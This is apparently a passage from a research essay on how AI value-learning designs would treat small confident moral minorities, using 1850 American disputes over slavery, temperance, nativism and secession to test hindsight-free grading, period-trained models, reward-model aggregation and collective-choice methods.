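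The Mormons' case shows that suppression can mislead a designer who uses it as the only criterion. A Missouri mob destroyed their press in 1833, and in 1838 the state's governor ordered the militia to exterminate them or drive them out. This persecution was at least as violent as anything white abolitionists had faced. It supports the Mormons' complaint about their treatment, but not Smith's revelations. Other Americans already knew from experience that people of different churches could live in the same state, so the complaint passes all three criteria.

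The combination therefore avoids a clear false positive among these groups, but it misses women's equality. Dropping the criterion about the majority's conduct would help the convention, whose result would then depend on the disputed testimony, but it would also remove one obstacle to the ban on alcohol. These verdicts come from people who know what happened to women's rights after 1850, so this test has the same problem as the first one.

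### Why modern graders know too much

*History LLMs* (Göttlich, Loibner and Voth) calls this problem a "curse of knowledge". A historian who studies the 1938 Munich Agreement cannot forget that the Second World War followed. Similarly, someone who grades the abolitionists today may forgive them for asserting black equality without argument, because the assertion was true, but look much harder for mistakes in Miller's calculation.

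A language model's training data may cover the outcomes too, and instructions to ignore them don't work well. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) examines telling models to forecast as if they had no information from after a chosen date. One model, told to stop at January 2023, still used the fact that Joe Biden later withdrew from the presidential race. Its Brier score, a measure of forecasting error on which 0 is perfect, was 0.13. On a question about a ceasefire that came after its training, the score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. The two questions may have differed in difficulty, but the paper concludes more broadly that telling a model to ignore information is no substitute for the model not having it.

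But a grader can perform well without remembering the answer. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, asked models about past American economic growth, giving them only a date. Some had trained only on text from before the period in question, so they could not have known the answer. Given one date with strong growth and one with weak growth, the best of these models would still have ranked them correctly about 64% of the time, by relying on general expectations about dates and eras. Most modern models did better than these on the same questions, and that difference is the evidence of memory.

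A grader could also guess well about moral minorities without remembering anything about them. Someone who had never heard of the abolitionists might favour a group that calls for liberty over one that warns about the Pope, because modern readers like liberty. Before concluding that a criterion works, researchers should check how often graders pick the right groups from their names and dates alone.

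### Asking a modern model to imitate the past

A modern model may be unable to judge a text as a careful reader of 1850 would. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tested something similar by asking GPT-4o to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. They gave it the date and a sample of the prose, then used another model to estimate when each continuation was written. The estimates clustered in the twenty-first century. Giving GPT-4o twenty examples instead of one did not help.

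Further training on period passages made the style much more convincing, but experts shown one real passage and three by models still picked the real one 56% of the time. They picked the further-trained model's version 30% of the time. Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025) also found that models trained from scratch on text from one period kept the periods more distinct.

Even experts struggled to decide what counted as anachronistic. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens asked three experts whether individual answers were plausible for 1914. They agreed 79% of the time, which is only moderate agreement because most answers were plausible and the experts would often have agreed by chance. They had difficulty deciding, for example, how ethnocentric a writer of 1914 should sound. A panel judging whether an imitation of an 1850 Virginian was prejudiced enough would have the same trouble.

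Newer models are much better mimics. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 866 questions from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. When GPT-6 was told to write something from a given year, a trained judge usually dated its prose to within four years of that year. Writing what a particular kind of person would have said was harder. Authentic answers average 90 on this part of the test. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 26. GPT-5.6 scored highest, at about 72, with GPT-6 Astra just behind.

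The remaining errors matter for grading because the models tend to exaggerate whatever now seems strange about the past. They add "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have said them, and make female characters too pious. A model playing a defender of slavery could likewise produce a caricature, and the abolitionists would then win too easily. A realistic defender would be more like Baxter, who saw exactly which premise he had to deny.

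### Training a model that stops at a date

A period-trained model is trained only on text from before a chosen date, so in principle it contains no later knowledge to ignore. *A Language Model from 1913* describes how researchers built one from about 54 billion tokens (words and pieces of words), nearly 98% of which came from books in Harvard Library's collections. The researchers removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' notices, which might reveal later facts, and built the model's vocabulary only from the old texts.

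They then had to teach it to answer questions without introducing modern ideas. Because ordinary training examples come from living people or modern models, the researchers made example answers from passages written before 1913. They rejected any answer that used a word missing from its source passage, apart from a short list of words such as "the". Modern models still helped write some of the questions and select the examples.

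Later knowledge still got into an early version of the model, which generated the claim that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 had abolished segregation. The researchers traced this to the journal of the House of Representatives. The library catalogue dated the whole series to 1789, when it began, so volumes from the 1960s passed the date filter. This leak would be particularly bad in a model meant to judge whether black Americans deserved equal rights.

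They also asked the finished model about events on both sides of its cutoff. One version showed some real knowledge of about 20% of the earlier events and 0.6% of the later ones. That is a good result, but the researchers warn that later social values may also have leaked in, and questions about events would not reveal them. Leaked values may be a more serious problem than leaked facts for grading moral claims.

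*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, that has had similar problems. Levine and colleagues trained it on English text from before 1931, but it has knowledge of the United Nations, and an earlier, smaller version could list the laws of Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. To improve the model's conversation, they had a modern model, Claude, score its answers, and they acknowledge that this shaped its behaviour anachronistically. After this training, the smaller version answered in modern-style lists.

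The model whose target date is closest to 1850 is a Classical Chinese language model. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, tried to train it on books written before 1840. The books had no publication dates, so Liu first dated each one by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. This method placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. When Liu gave the trained model a list of emperors' reigns ending with the one current in 1840, its continuation correctly began with the next reign, which started after the cutoff.

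Liu rebuilt the collection and then searched it for signs of later writing. The first search looked for the same names and phrases that the cleaning rules removed, so it could show only that the rules had run. A second search, for different signs, found at least four books from after 1840 and a medical classic that still contained 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. Designers who check a moral criterion only on the cases that suggested it make the mistake Liu would have made by stopping after the first search.

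Careful dating reduces these leaks but doesn't eliminate them. For *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) collected about 3.1 billion words of Polish published between 1800 and 1918. Thirteen of the documents were scans from a lending collection that holds modern editions, and the archive's date field had flagged none of them. Kocur estimates that even after cleaning, later writing from another source, a library of transcribed literary works, made up 0.04% to 0.38% of the whole collection.

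None of these models could grade the five minorities without hindsight. According to Liu, the documented English ones have cutoffs between 1875 and 1946, so their training text could all include accounts of the Civil War and emancipation. A suitable model's training text would have to stop at the end of 1850, which leaves much less to train on, because publishers produced more books as the century went on. Cost is a lesser obstacle. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens estimated that training their small model on books from 1880 to 1914 cost $1,440, but its writing was noticeably less coherent than a modern model's.

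### A blinded grading experiment

Researchers could combine human readers with a new model that stops at 1850. The human readers know the outcomes but could work from disguised documents, while the model could read the originals. A reasonable design would have six steps:

1. One team chooses forty disputes from before 1850, most of them obscure, and records which minorities were right. It judges them by what the disputed practices did to people, not by who won.
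2. A second team, which does not see those verdicts, collects each minority's leading text, the best replies, and the evidence on testimony, suppression and trials, all from before the cut-off.
3. An editor replaces the names of people, places and causes in the copies for human readers.
4. The researchers publish the criteria, the pass marks and the combinations they will test before anyone starts grading.
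5. Human readers, the 1850 model and a modern model of the same design grade every file separately.
6. The human readers say which disputes they recognised, and the researchers analyse those marks separately.

The modern model would help to measure hindsight. Levine and colleagues built a "modern twin" with the same architecture as their 1930 model but trained it on web pages. If the twin gave the abolitionists much higher marks than the 1850 model did, hindsight would be one explanation. But as *Time Machine Experiments* points out, the models now available also differ in style and ability, so the date of their training data may not be the only cause of a gap between them.

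A series of models would give a cleaner comparison. To see how later sources changed the results, Liu trained three smaller models in the same way on Chinese collections covering different periods. Researchers could do the same with English texts ending in 1830, 1850 and 1870. If the abolitionists' marks rose a little between the 1830 and 1850 models and then jumped in the 1870 model, whose training texts covered emancipation, much of the later rise would probably reflect hindsight.

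The researchers should also ask each model for reasons, and ask more than once. *Time Machine Experiments* had models complete sentences about contested conduct, such as a married woman taking a paid job when her husband could support her, with a verdict and a reason. It sampled many completions because a model may take different positions on different attempts. A grading experiment could use the same format for each premise of an argument and report how often the model accepted it.

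Forty disputes would give only a rough answer. If 20 of the minorities were right and 20 wrong, and 16 of the right ones and 4 of the wrong ones passed, the estimated likelihood ratio would be 4, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.6 to 10. Across that range, a pass would raise a 5% chance of being right to between about 8% and 34%.

The disguise may also fail, because readers can probably recognise slavery in almost any account that includes whippings, runaways and the sale of children. Taking those details out would remove the evidence the readers are supposed to judge. Obscure disputes are easier to disguise, so they should make up most of the sample, but the researchers would then learn less about how the criteria work on an injustice as large as slavery.

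The 1850 model would have a different weakness. Its training text would not reveal who won, but it would reflect the opinions of the people who wrote and published books. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues note that published writing disproportionately reflects the experience of elites, and that testing whether a model represents people drawn at random from the streets of 1850 would require a very different test. Slaves wrote very few of the books. Kocur's models reproduce the prejudices of their sources, including antisemitism, and an American model of 1850 would very likely repeat claims of black inferiority.

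If such a model rejected the abolitionists' case, it might only be predicting what most writers of the time would have said, so a designer trying to correct majority opinion could end up relying on it. Researchers could measure part of the prejudice by giving the model the same testimony twice, once attributed to a black witness and once to a white one, and comparing the marks. They could adjust for any difference, but prejudice also affects the facts in the model's training text and the premises its answers rely on.

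Hindsight could also enter through which books survived, even if every date were correct. Librarians and collectors decided after 1850 what to keep, and they may have preserved abolitionist pamphlets more carefully because abolition won. Göttlich and colleagues report a similar warning from a researcher named Ahmad that such models inherit the inequalities in which records survive and which archives digitise. Researchers could partly check for this by comparing a model's sources with publishers' catalogues from the 1840s.

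For these reasons, the 1850 model would be most useful on questions that require little moral judgment. We could use it to assess whether fear of revolt explained the burning of pamphlets written for white voters, or whether reports from Antigua supported predictions of massacre. If its answers favored the abolitionists despite the prejudices of 1850, those prejudices would make the result more convincing, just as Brisbane's failure to refute Wayland is stronger evidence because he owned slaves.

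## How value-learning designs treat a small, confident group

A minority that meets every criterion gets no extra weight until a designer changes how training uses its judgments. Designers can do this in several ways, which would have led to very different treatment of the five minorities.

### How training removes a 3% minority

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

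P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two answers, and e is about 2.718. Engineers adjust the scores until the formula fits the raters' choices as well as possible. If slavery is the disputed practice in the earlier example, where raters split 97 to 3, the best fit scores the answer that excuses slavery about 3.48 points higher than the other (ln(97/3)).

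Anyone can still recover the 3% minority by putting 3.48 back into the formula. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that the minority disappears when engineers train the language model only to earn high scores. Engineers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, and a number called β sets the penalty's strength. If the starting model gave both answers equally often, training ends with odds of (97/3)^(1/β) to 1 in favour of the excuse. With β at 1, the model would condemn slavery in 3% of its answers. With β at 0.1, it would do so about once in a quadrillion answers. The same β produces the extreme result that Slocum and colleagues calculated for an 80 to 20 split.

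The same paper proposes a different penalty, which would keep the model's answers in the same proportions as the raters', but only for questions of opinion with no single correct answer. In 1850 people disagreed about whether slavery was such a question. A designer who thought it was would have preserved the abolitionists' 3% share of the answers, while one who thought it had a correct answer would probably have used the majority's.

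Small groups also lose influence inside the reward model. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove that a single reward model learns the average of all groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. The smaller and more unusual a group is, the further the model must be from what that group wants. To test this, they used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different tastes. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model correctly predicted about 70% of one group's choices. When the other group outnumbered it ten to one, the figure fell to 42%, worse than guessing.

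### One multiplier for every confident minority

The simplest repair is to count each member of a small group several times. If the group's share of the people consulted is m and each member counts w times, its weighted share is wm / (wm + 1 − m). This passes one half when w is greater than (1 − m)/m. For a group of 3% the threshold is 97/3, or about 32.3, so a weight of 33 is enough. (Consulting slaves as well would cut it to about 5.)

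A designer with no criterion for choosing between minorities has to give them all the same multiplier. With a multiplier of 33, any group above about 2.9% outvotes everyone else on its own issue. The shares in this table are invented, because nobody polled free Americans on these questions in 1850.

| Claim | Share of people | Share after a weight of 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Slavery must end | 3% | 51% |
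| The law should ban the sale of alcohol | 15% | 85% |
| Immigrants should wait twenty-one years to vote | 10% | 79% |
| Christ will return very soon | 0.2% | 6% |
| Slave states should secede | 5% | 63% |

The multiplier most helps groups that already have many supporters. Abolition barely wins with 3% support, and with 2% it would lose, getting 40% of the weighted vote. A smaller multiplier is no better, because at 10 the ban on alcohol still wins with 64% while abolition gets only 24%.

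Abolition would lose even at a weight of 33 if the fire-eaters got the same weight on slavery, which was their issue too. Out of 100 people, the three abolitionists would have 99 votes. The five fire-eaters would have 165 votes against abolition, and the other 92 people would add 92 more. Abolition would get 28% of the vote.

### Choosing a jury of raters

In 2022, researchers at Stanford University proposed jury learning, which replaces the pooled vote with a panel. Engineers train a model to predict how each rater would judge an answer. The designer decides what kinds of people should sit on the panel, and the system draws raters who fit and combines their predicted judgments.

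Drawing the jurors at random would not have helped the abolitionists. If they were 3% of the population, a jury of twelve would include none of them 69% of the time and two or more about 5% of the time. Reserving seats for abolitionists by name would break the rule against naming a cause, and reserving them for every confident minority would also seat the pro-slavery fire-eaters.

A designer could instead apply the testimony criterion to the jury's composition by reserving half the seats for people who bear the burden of the practice or proposal. A twelve-person jury on slavery would then have six slaves and six free people. If every slave and 3% of free people voted for abolition, the jury would split six to six about five times in six, and abolition would win the other times.

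Slaves would also fill the reserved seats on secession, and the proposal would lose heavily because most free jurors opposed it too. The nativists would lose to immigrants and unpersuaded native-born jurors. On alcohol, the designer would have to divide the seats between drinkers' families and people who drank moderately or sold drink, and that choice would probably decide the verdict. The Millerites' prediction burdened no particular group, so it would go to an ordinary jury and fail.

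This result is better than any multiplier gives, but it depends on how ties are broken. If ties favour existing law, slavery continues. The designer also needs real judgments from slaves before a model can predict how they would vote, and in 1850 that would have meant relying on fugitives and people who had gained their freedom.

### Pleasing the least satisfied group

Chakraborty and colleagues base their remedy on an egalitarian rule from economics, which says that society should raise the welfare of whoever has least. They train a separate reward model for each group of raters. At every training step, they find the group that the language model satisfies least and adjust the language model to satisfy that group better.

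The researchers' method sorts raters into groups without requiring group labels in advance. They begin with several reward models, assign each rater to the model that best predicts their choices, retrain each model on the choices of the raters assigned to it, and repeat. In their experiments, this sorted every rater correctly after four rounds.

A test of the method used film reviews, with 80% of the simulated raters preferring positive reviews and 20% preferring short ones. Ordinary training produced long, positive reviews, while the new method produced short, positive ones that satisfied both groups.

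A review can be both positive and short, but an answer cannot both condemn and defend slavery. Suppose the model condemns slavery in a fraction q of its answers and defends it in the rest. The abolitionists' satisfaction is q and the fire-eaters' is 1 − q, so maximizing the lower of the two sets q to one half. The model would condemn slavery in half its answers and defend it in the other half, whatever the size of either group. By the same reasoning, the Millerites would get half of all answers about the end of the world, as long as their opponents care as much as they do.

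The result also depends on how the designer measures satisfaction. If the fire-eaters always gave ratings half as high, so that their score was (1 − q)/2, the balance would move to q = 1/3, and they would get two-thirds of the answers because they gave lower ratings.

If the designer measured how well people lived, rather than how satisfied raters were with answers, slaves would be the worst-off group and the egalitarian rule would favour them very strongly. But a designer who chose that measure would already have decided that slaves' lives count.

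### Agreement across opposed camps

Another approach, called bridging, rewards statements that win support from people who usually disagree. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) mentions its use in Twitter's Community Notes and in a project that gathered principles for a language model through pol.is, a website where people vote on each other's statements.

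A simple value-learning design scores each statement by its support in whichever camp likes it least. If the camps in 1850 were North and South, immediate abolition would have scored almost nothing because the South opposed it, and so would secession because the North opposed it. The claim that heavy drinking ruins families would have scored very high. Hostility to Catholics existed in both regions, so the nativists would probably have outscored the abolitionists. The Compromise of 1850, which included the Fugitive Slave Act, might have scored higher than any of these reforms.

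The scores change if the camps are slaves and free people. Abolition would then have the support of nearly all the slaves and 3% of the free, for a score of 3%, while the claim that slavery is a positive good would score close to zero. Both would lose to a statement such as "Masters should not whip people without cause", which many people in both camps could accept, so a system that looked for agreement would have recommended milder slavery.

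Klingefjord and colleagues add that bridging tends to favour vague statements. One top-ranked principle on pol.is was that the model should choose the response with "the most good qualities", which both Garrison, an abolitionist, and Rhett, a defender of slavery, could have voted for.

### Answers that are more popular than people expect

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a way for an informed minority to overrule the majority even when nobody knows who is informed. Researchers ask each person for an answer and a guess about how many others will give the same answer. They then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

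Their example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose that 60% of people say yes when the true answer is no, and that 90% would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital. People know both figures but not which case they are in, so they predict a yes vote somewhere in between, perhaps 78% on average. The actual yes vote is only 60%, while "no" gets 40% against a predicted 22%, so the method chooses "no".

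The method works because people who know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania also know that most others will think it is Philadelphia, while those who believe it is Philadelphia see no reason for anyone to disagree.

Prelec and colleagues prove that no method using only votes and confidence can always find the right answer, even if everyone reasons perfectly. They describe two questions on which two-thirds of people say yes with 67% confidence and one-third say no with 83% confidence. The right answer is no to the first question and yes to the second. Their method also uses people's predictions of how others will vote, and chooses the answer that gets more votes than predicted. People expect 81% to say yes to the first question and 42% to the second. The actual figure is 67% for both, so the method chooses "no" for the first and "yes" for the second. Across 490 real questions about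 state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the method made 21% fewer errors than majority voting.

The method's result on slavery would have depended on how many people were expected to condemn it. If 3% of those consulted did so, the method would have chosen abolition had people expected 2%, but slavery had they expected 5%. The overestimate seems more likely, because the petitions, the mobs and the gag rule had made abolitionists famous. The method would probably have rejected secessionists for the same reason, since they were also noisy. The nativists met in secret lodges, so people could easily have underestimated their numbers, and the method would then have endorsed their cause. It could also have favoured the remaining Millerites if most people assumed that none were left.

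These odd results follow from breaking the method's assumptions. Prelec and colleagues assume that people agree on the possible situations and on how many votes each answer would get in each. They also assume that each person's private evidence is independent of everyone else's. Americans in 1850 had no shared idea of how many people would condemn slavery if it were wrong and how many if it were right. Many philosophers think that basic moral truths could not have been otherwise, which makes it hard even to describe the comparison. The evidence was not independent either, since thousands of people got their views from the same few sermons and newspapers. Prelec and colleagues also warn that when the available evidence is misleading, the answer that fits it best may be wrong.

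The method seems better suited to the factual disputes behind a moral disagreement. Much like a respondent who knew about Harrisburg, someone who had read Thome and Kimball's report on Antigua could have said that emancipation there had not led to a massacre, while expecting most Americans to say that it had.

Comparing people's views with what they expect others to say could also reveal hidden dissent. Suppose that in an anonymous survey 15% of white Virginians said slavery was wrong, but on average they expected only 5% to say so. The gap would suggest that people were hiding their doubts, which would be unsurprising in a state that jailed people for expressing them. But people also hide opinions that deserve contempt, so the gap shows only that a view is more common than it looks.

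### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues object to both averaging and bridging because people's values can improve with experience, and a method that looks for the middle ignores whoever has learned most. Their alternative is the moral graph, a map of values linked by judgments about which is wiser. They tried it with 500 Americans and three divisive questions, including what a chatbot should say to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The process has five steps:

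1. A chatbot asks each participant what they would pay attention to when answering. If someone begins with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it asks about choices they have made themselves.
2. The chatbot writes the answers up as a "values card", a short list of things to look for.
3. GPT-4 writes stories in which an imaginary person moves from one participant's value to another's, and participants say whether that person became wiser.
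4. If most of those who read a story say yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one.
5. The researchers rank the values with PageRank, a method that Google developed for web pages. A value ranks highly when arrows reach it from other highly ranked values.

Here, one value is "wiser" than another if someone who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second, because the first shows what mattered in the second or balances it against other concerns.

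The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, and 89% of participants thought it treated their own value fairly. The most common value among women who had considered an abortion was "informed autonomy", or helping the girl make her own informed choice. As more people took part, it rose to the top of the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. Nobody had told the system that these women had relevant experience. This would encourage a designer in 1850 who wanted slaves' knowledge to count without giving them extra votes.

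Every arrow in the graph would still have needed a majority. Most free Americans would not have said that a planter became wiser by joining Garrison, but they might have accepted smaller steps. Suppose they agreed that a law-abiding planter grows wiser when he also keeps families together, and wiser again when he asks those families what they want. PageRank could then rank asking slaves what they want above following the law, even if few people would have agreed to that comparison directly. A fire-eater could have proposed a different path, from leaving people alone to taking responsibility for dependants. Much would depend on which stories the language model wrote, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the graph.

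The interviews would also have removed the political demands of most of the groups. Klingefjord and colleagues call a statement ideological if it aims to justify one social order over another, and they try to replace such statements with personal values. "Slavery must end at once", "The law should ban alcohol" and "The South should secede" are all ideological in this sense. A temperance crusader might have ended up with a card about noticing whether a drinker's children have eaten. Garrison's card might have been about noticing when somebody cannot refuse, which slaveholders could have approved of while keeping their slaves.

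Klingefjord and colleagues accept that some conflicts are basically about power, where one side can win only if the other loses. Their process can't resolve these conflicts, so they suggest voting or separate models for different people. In 1850, voting would have returned the decision about slavery to the majority. Separate models would have given slaveholders and abolitionists the answers each liked, while slaves would have had no model. The same problem affects the 2026 proposal that language models should learn personal preferences instead of aggregated ones, because the person an answer harms is often not the person who asked for it.

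### Following and predicting moral change

All these designs use judgments from a single time. Qiu and colleagues instead treat nine centuries of text as nine steps and set three tasks. In Follow, an AI system must stay close to people's values as those values change. Predict, mentioned earlier, rewards closeness to the values of later centuries. In Coevolve, the AI system and people's values influence each other. The researchers train the model that stands in for people on the AI system's output, then measure whether that model still moves towards the values of later centuries.

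Qiu and colleagues tried two kinds of solution. One retrains the system on each new century's judgments, and the other extends past trends into the future. If 1% of people preferred an answer in one century and 3% in the next, extending the trend in a straight line gives 5% in the century after. Neither kind consistently did better, but extending a straight line generally did worse than retraining on each century's judgments or fitting a curve. They call these results exploratory.

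In 1850, a system that extended trends would have given different answers depending on which trend its designer chose. Defenders of slavery had become bolder since the founding, temperance demands had become stricter, and nativist lodges were growing fast. The Liberty Party's vote also grew, from about 7,100 in 1840 to 62,000 in 1844. Extending that growth in a straight line gives about 117,000 votes in 1848, but by then most of the party had joined the less demanding Free Soilers. The trend in votes would have predicted success for antislavery politics without showing that its aims had changed.

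The Coevolve task is the most relevant one for a designer who wants to give a minority extra weight. If people learn their values partly from the system, giving one group extra weight changes the opinions collected for the next round of training. If the designer chose the wrong group, those opinions could then appear to support the choice.

### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, tries to correct people's mistakes before counting their wishes. Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* quotes the 2004 definition, which begins with what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster". An extremely capable AI would build a detailed model of each person's mind and work out how their wishes would change with better knowledge and more time to think. It would then act on the wishes that people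 shared after these changes.

Better knowledge would have refuted several claims that slaveholders relied on, such as the figures for insanity in the 1840 census. It would also have shown Miller's followers that nothing would happen on 22 October. But it might not have been enough to end slavery. Some planters already knew how their slaves lived, and a planter who became the man he wished to be might only have become a kinder master. Nobody in 1850 could have carried out the procedure to check, so every group could claim that the result would favor its view. Garrison, Miller and Rhett each believed that better-informed people would agree with him.

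Before the AI can begin, the designers also have to decide whose wishes to include. The usual proposal includes all living humans and nobody else. Moret compares this with including only men, or only the head of the company that builds the AI. Anyone left out would matter only as far as the people included came to care about them. Slaves would have been in that position if an 1850 version had included only citizens.

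Moret would have the AI count the wishes of every sentient being, including farmed and wild animals and any digital minds people create. A being would qualify if there was a real chance it was sentient, because excluding it by mistake could cause terrible suffering. Future beings would count only once they existed. If the AI counted in advance all the beings its actions would create, it could produce huge numbers of digital minds with easily satisfied wishes, and their wishes would outweigh everyone else's.

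In 1850 this rule would have included slaves without any argument about race, as well as the animals that vegetarians were campaigning for. The census that year counted about 30 million pigs, more than the country's people, so the designers would have needed a way to compare a pig's wishes with a person's. Yudkowsky has objected that animals' extrapolated wishes might lead to results that humans dislike. Moret admits that nobody knows what a squirrel would want after extrapolation, but thinks leaving animals out is the greater risk. Moret also accepts that other considerations could outweigh this one in practice.

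### When groups know the criterion

If a system gives some groups extra weight, every group has a reason to look like one of them. In the earlier illustration with 1,000 dissenting groups, 40 right groups and 190 wrong ones passed the first test, so about 17% of those that passed were right. If the designer publishes the test and wrong groups learn to pass it 60% of the time, 570 of them pass along with the 40 right ones. The share of passing groups that are right then falls to under 7%, barely above the 5% among all 1,000 groups.

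Some criteria are much easier to fake than others. A group with money can hire a good writer to improve its argument. It can present a few paid or frightened witnesses as the voice of the people affected. Maria Monk's publishers, for example, presented her as a former nun. A group can also provoke a ban and then complain of suppression. Evidence from opponents or disinterested outsiders is harder to fake. Abolitionists cited advertisements for runaways that slaveholders had written, and temperance crusaders cited premiums that marine insurers had set.

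A majority can also try to cheat, sometimes with good results. To stop the abolitionists from meeting the suppression criterion, Virginia's legislators could have repealed the 1848 speech law. The abolitionists would have lost some weight but gained the right to speak in Virginia. Legislators could also have responded to the testimony criterion by forcing slaves to praise their masters, which would have made things worse.

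Designs without an explicit criterion have similar weaknesses. If a group's members get a multiplier of 33, one false name on the membership list counts as much as 33 honest people who aren't on it. If the system tries to please the least satisfied group, members can exaggerate their dissatisfaction, or a few people can vote alike until the system treats them as a separate group.

*Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) notes that the surprisingly popular method assumes respondents don't answer strategically. Suppose nativists make up 10% of respondents and everyone expects them to make up 11%. Their answer loses because it is less popular than predicted. But if the nativists all pretend to expect 0%, the average prediction falls to 9.9% and their answer wins. Prelec and colleagues recommend paying people according to a formula that rewards accurate predictions and surprisingly common answers.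 People who want the payment then do best by answering honestly, but those who care more about their cause may still lie.

Klingefjord and colleagues think values cards are fairly hard to fake, because a person has to describe what they notice when they live by a value. They claim only that the cards protect against sincere people who repeat slogans, and they leave deliberate manipulation for later work. A language model could now write a convincing card for someone who had never lived by the value.

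Designers could keep the criterion secret, but then the people whose votes it reduced couldn't check it or object to it. A better precaution is to rely mainly on evidence from before the criterion was public. This precaution works only once for each criterion, and it puts new movements at a disadvantage.

### Attention and authority

The damage from giving extra weight to the wrong minority depends on how the weight is used. It can prompt someone to investigate the minority's claim, or it can let the claim determine what the system does.

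In 1850, a system that gave the abolitionists attention could have collected former slaves' accounts, checked the census figures and looked at the results of emancipation in Antigua. It could have shown all this to anyone who asked about slavery, while still reporting that most free Americans accepted it. If the system had given the abolitionists authority, they would have decided what it recommended, and it might have refused to help a marshal find a runaway.

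Authority and attention have very different requirements. If the designer gives authority to all 230 groups that pass before anyone games the test, the average benefit from one of the 40 right groups must be at least 4.75 times the average harm from one of the 190 wrong ones, or the policy does more harm than good. Giving them attention instead means doing 230 investigations to make 40 discoveries, so the average discovery must be worth at least 5.75 times the effort of an investigation. For an injustice on the scale of slavery, an investigation would be worth far more than the effort. It is much less clear that authority would be worth the risk when some of the wrong groups resemble the fire-eaters.

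But attention can be wasted. Congress could have set up a committee on slavery and let it deliberate for decades. Douglass objected to treating the humanity of slaves as an open question, and an endless inquiry would have done that. Attention also publicizes false claims. An official investigation of Morse's Austrian plot might have persuaded some people that there was something to investigate, and Catholic immigrants would have suffered for it.

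A designer can reduce these drawbacks by setting conditions on the attention a small group receives. The investigators should say at the start which findings would change the system's answer and when they will report. In the debate over emancipation, for example, they could have agreed to stop presenting massacre as a likely result if they found that none had followed emancipation in the British colonies. If the investigators missed their deadline, the system could at least stop treating the majority's claim as established.

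### Temporary and permanent weight

Authority is less dangerous when a designer can withdraw it and repair the harm it caused. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) thinks committing now to one vision of an ideal future would be a serious mistake, because people still have so much to learn about morality. He aims for "viatopia", a condition in which many moral views can flourish, many futures remain possible, and people make major decisions after careful reflection. The series also discusses explicitly temporary commitments. One of its essays, *How to make the future better*, suggests delaying large-scale use of space resources, because how people first divide them could have very long-lasting effects.

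The designer of a value learner could give a minority authority for five years and then require a fresh decision. The designer would keep a copy of the earlier model and a separate group of raters who had not used the new one, so that the new model's influence on opinion did not distort the review. This would cost money, and groups would campaign before every renewal. People who relied on the system's protection would not know how long it would last.

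An expiry date doesn't make the consequences reversible. A town that bans liquor for a year can issue licences again, although some tavern keepers will have gone out of business. Immigrants who regain the vote cannot take part in the elections they missed. A Millerite who gives away his farm may never get it back, and a state that secedes may start a war before anyone can review the decision.

A cautious designer might let minority judgments stop the system from helping with irreversible acts, but not let them start any. In 1850, such a system would have declined to help return a runaway slave. If that was a mistake, someone could later compensate the owner. If the system had helped and that was the mistake, a trader might already have sold the man to a plantation where nobody could find him. The rule would also have kept the system from helping the fire-eaters secede. But other minorities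 could use the same power to obstruct. Nativists could have objected to every grant of citizenship as hard to undo, which would have kept applicants waiting.

This kind of caution also treats the existing situation as reversible, but for many people it was not. If one slave in fifty died each year, about 64,000 people would have died in slavery for every year the system waited for better evidence.
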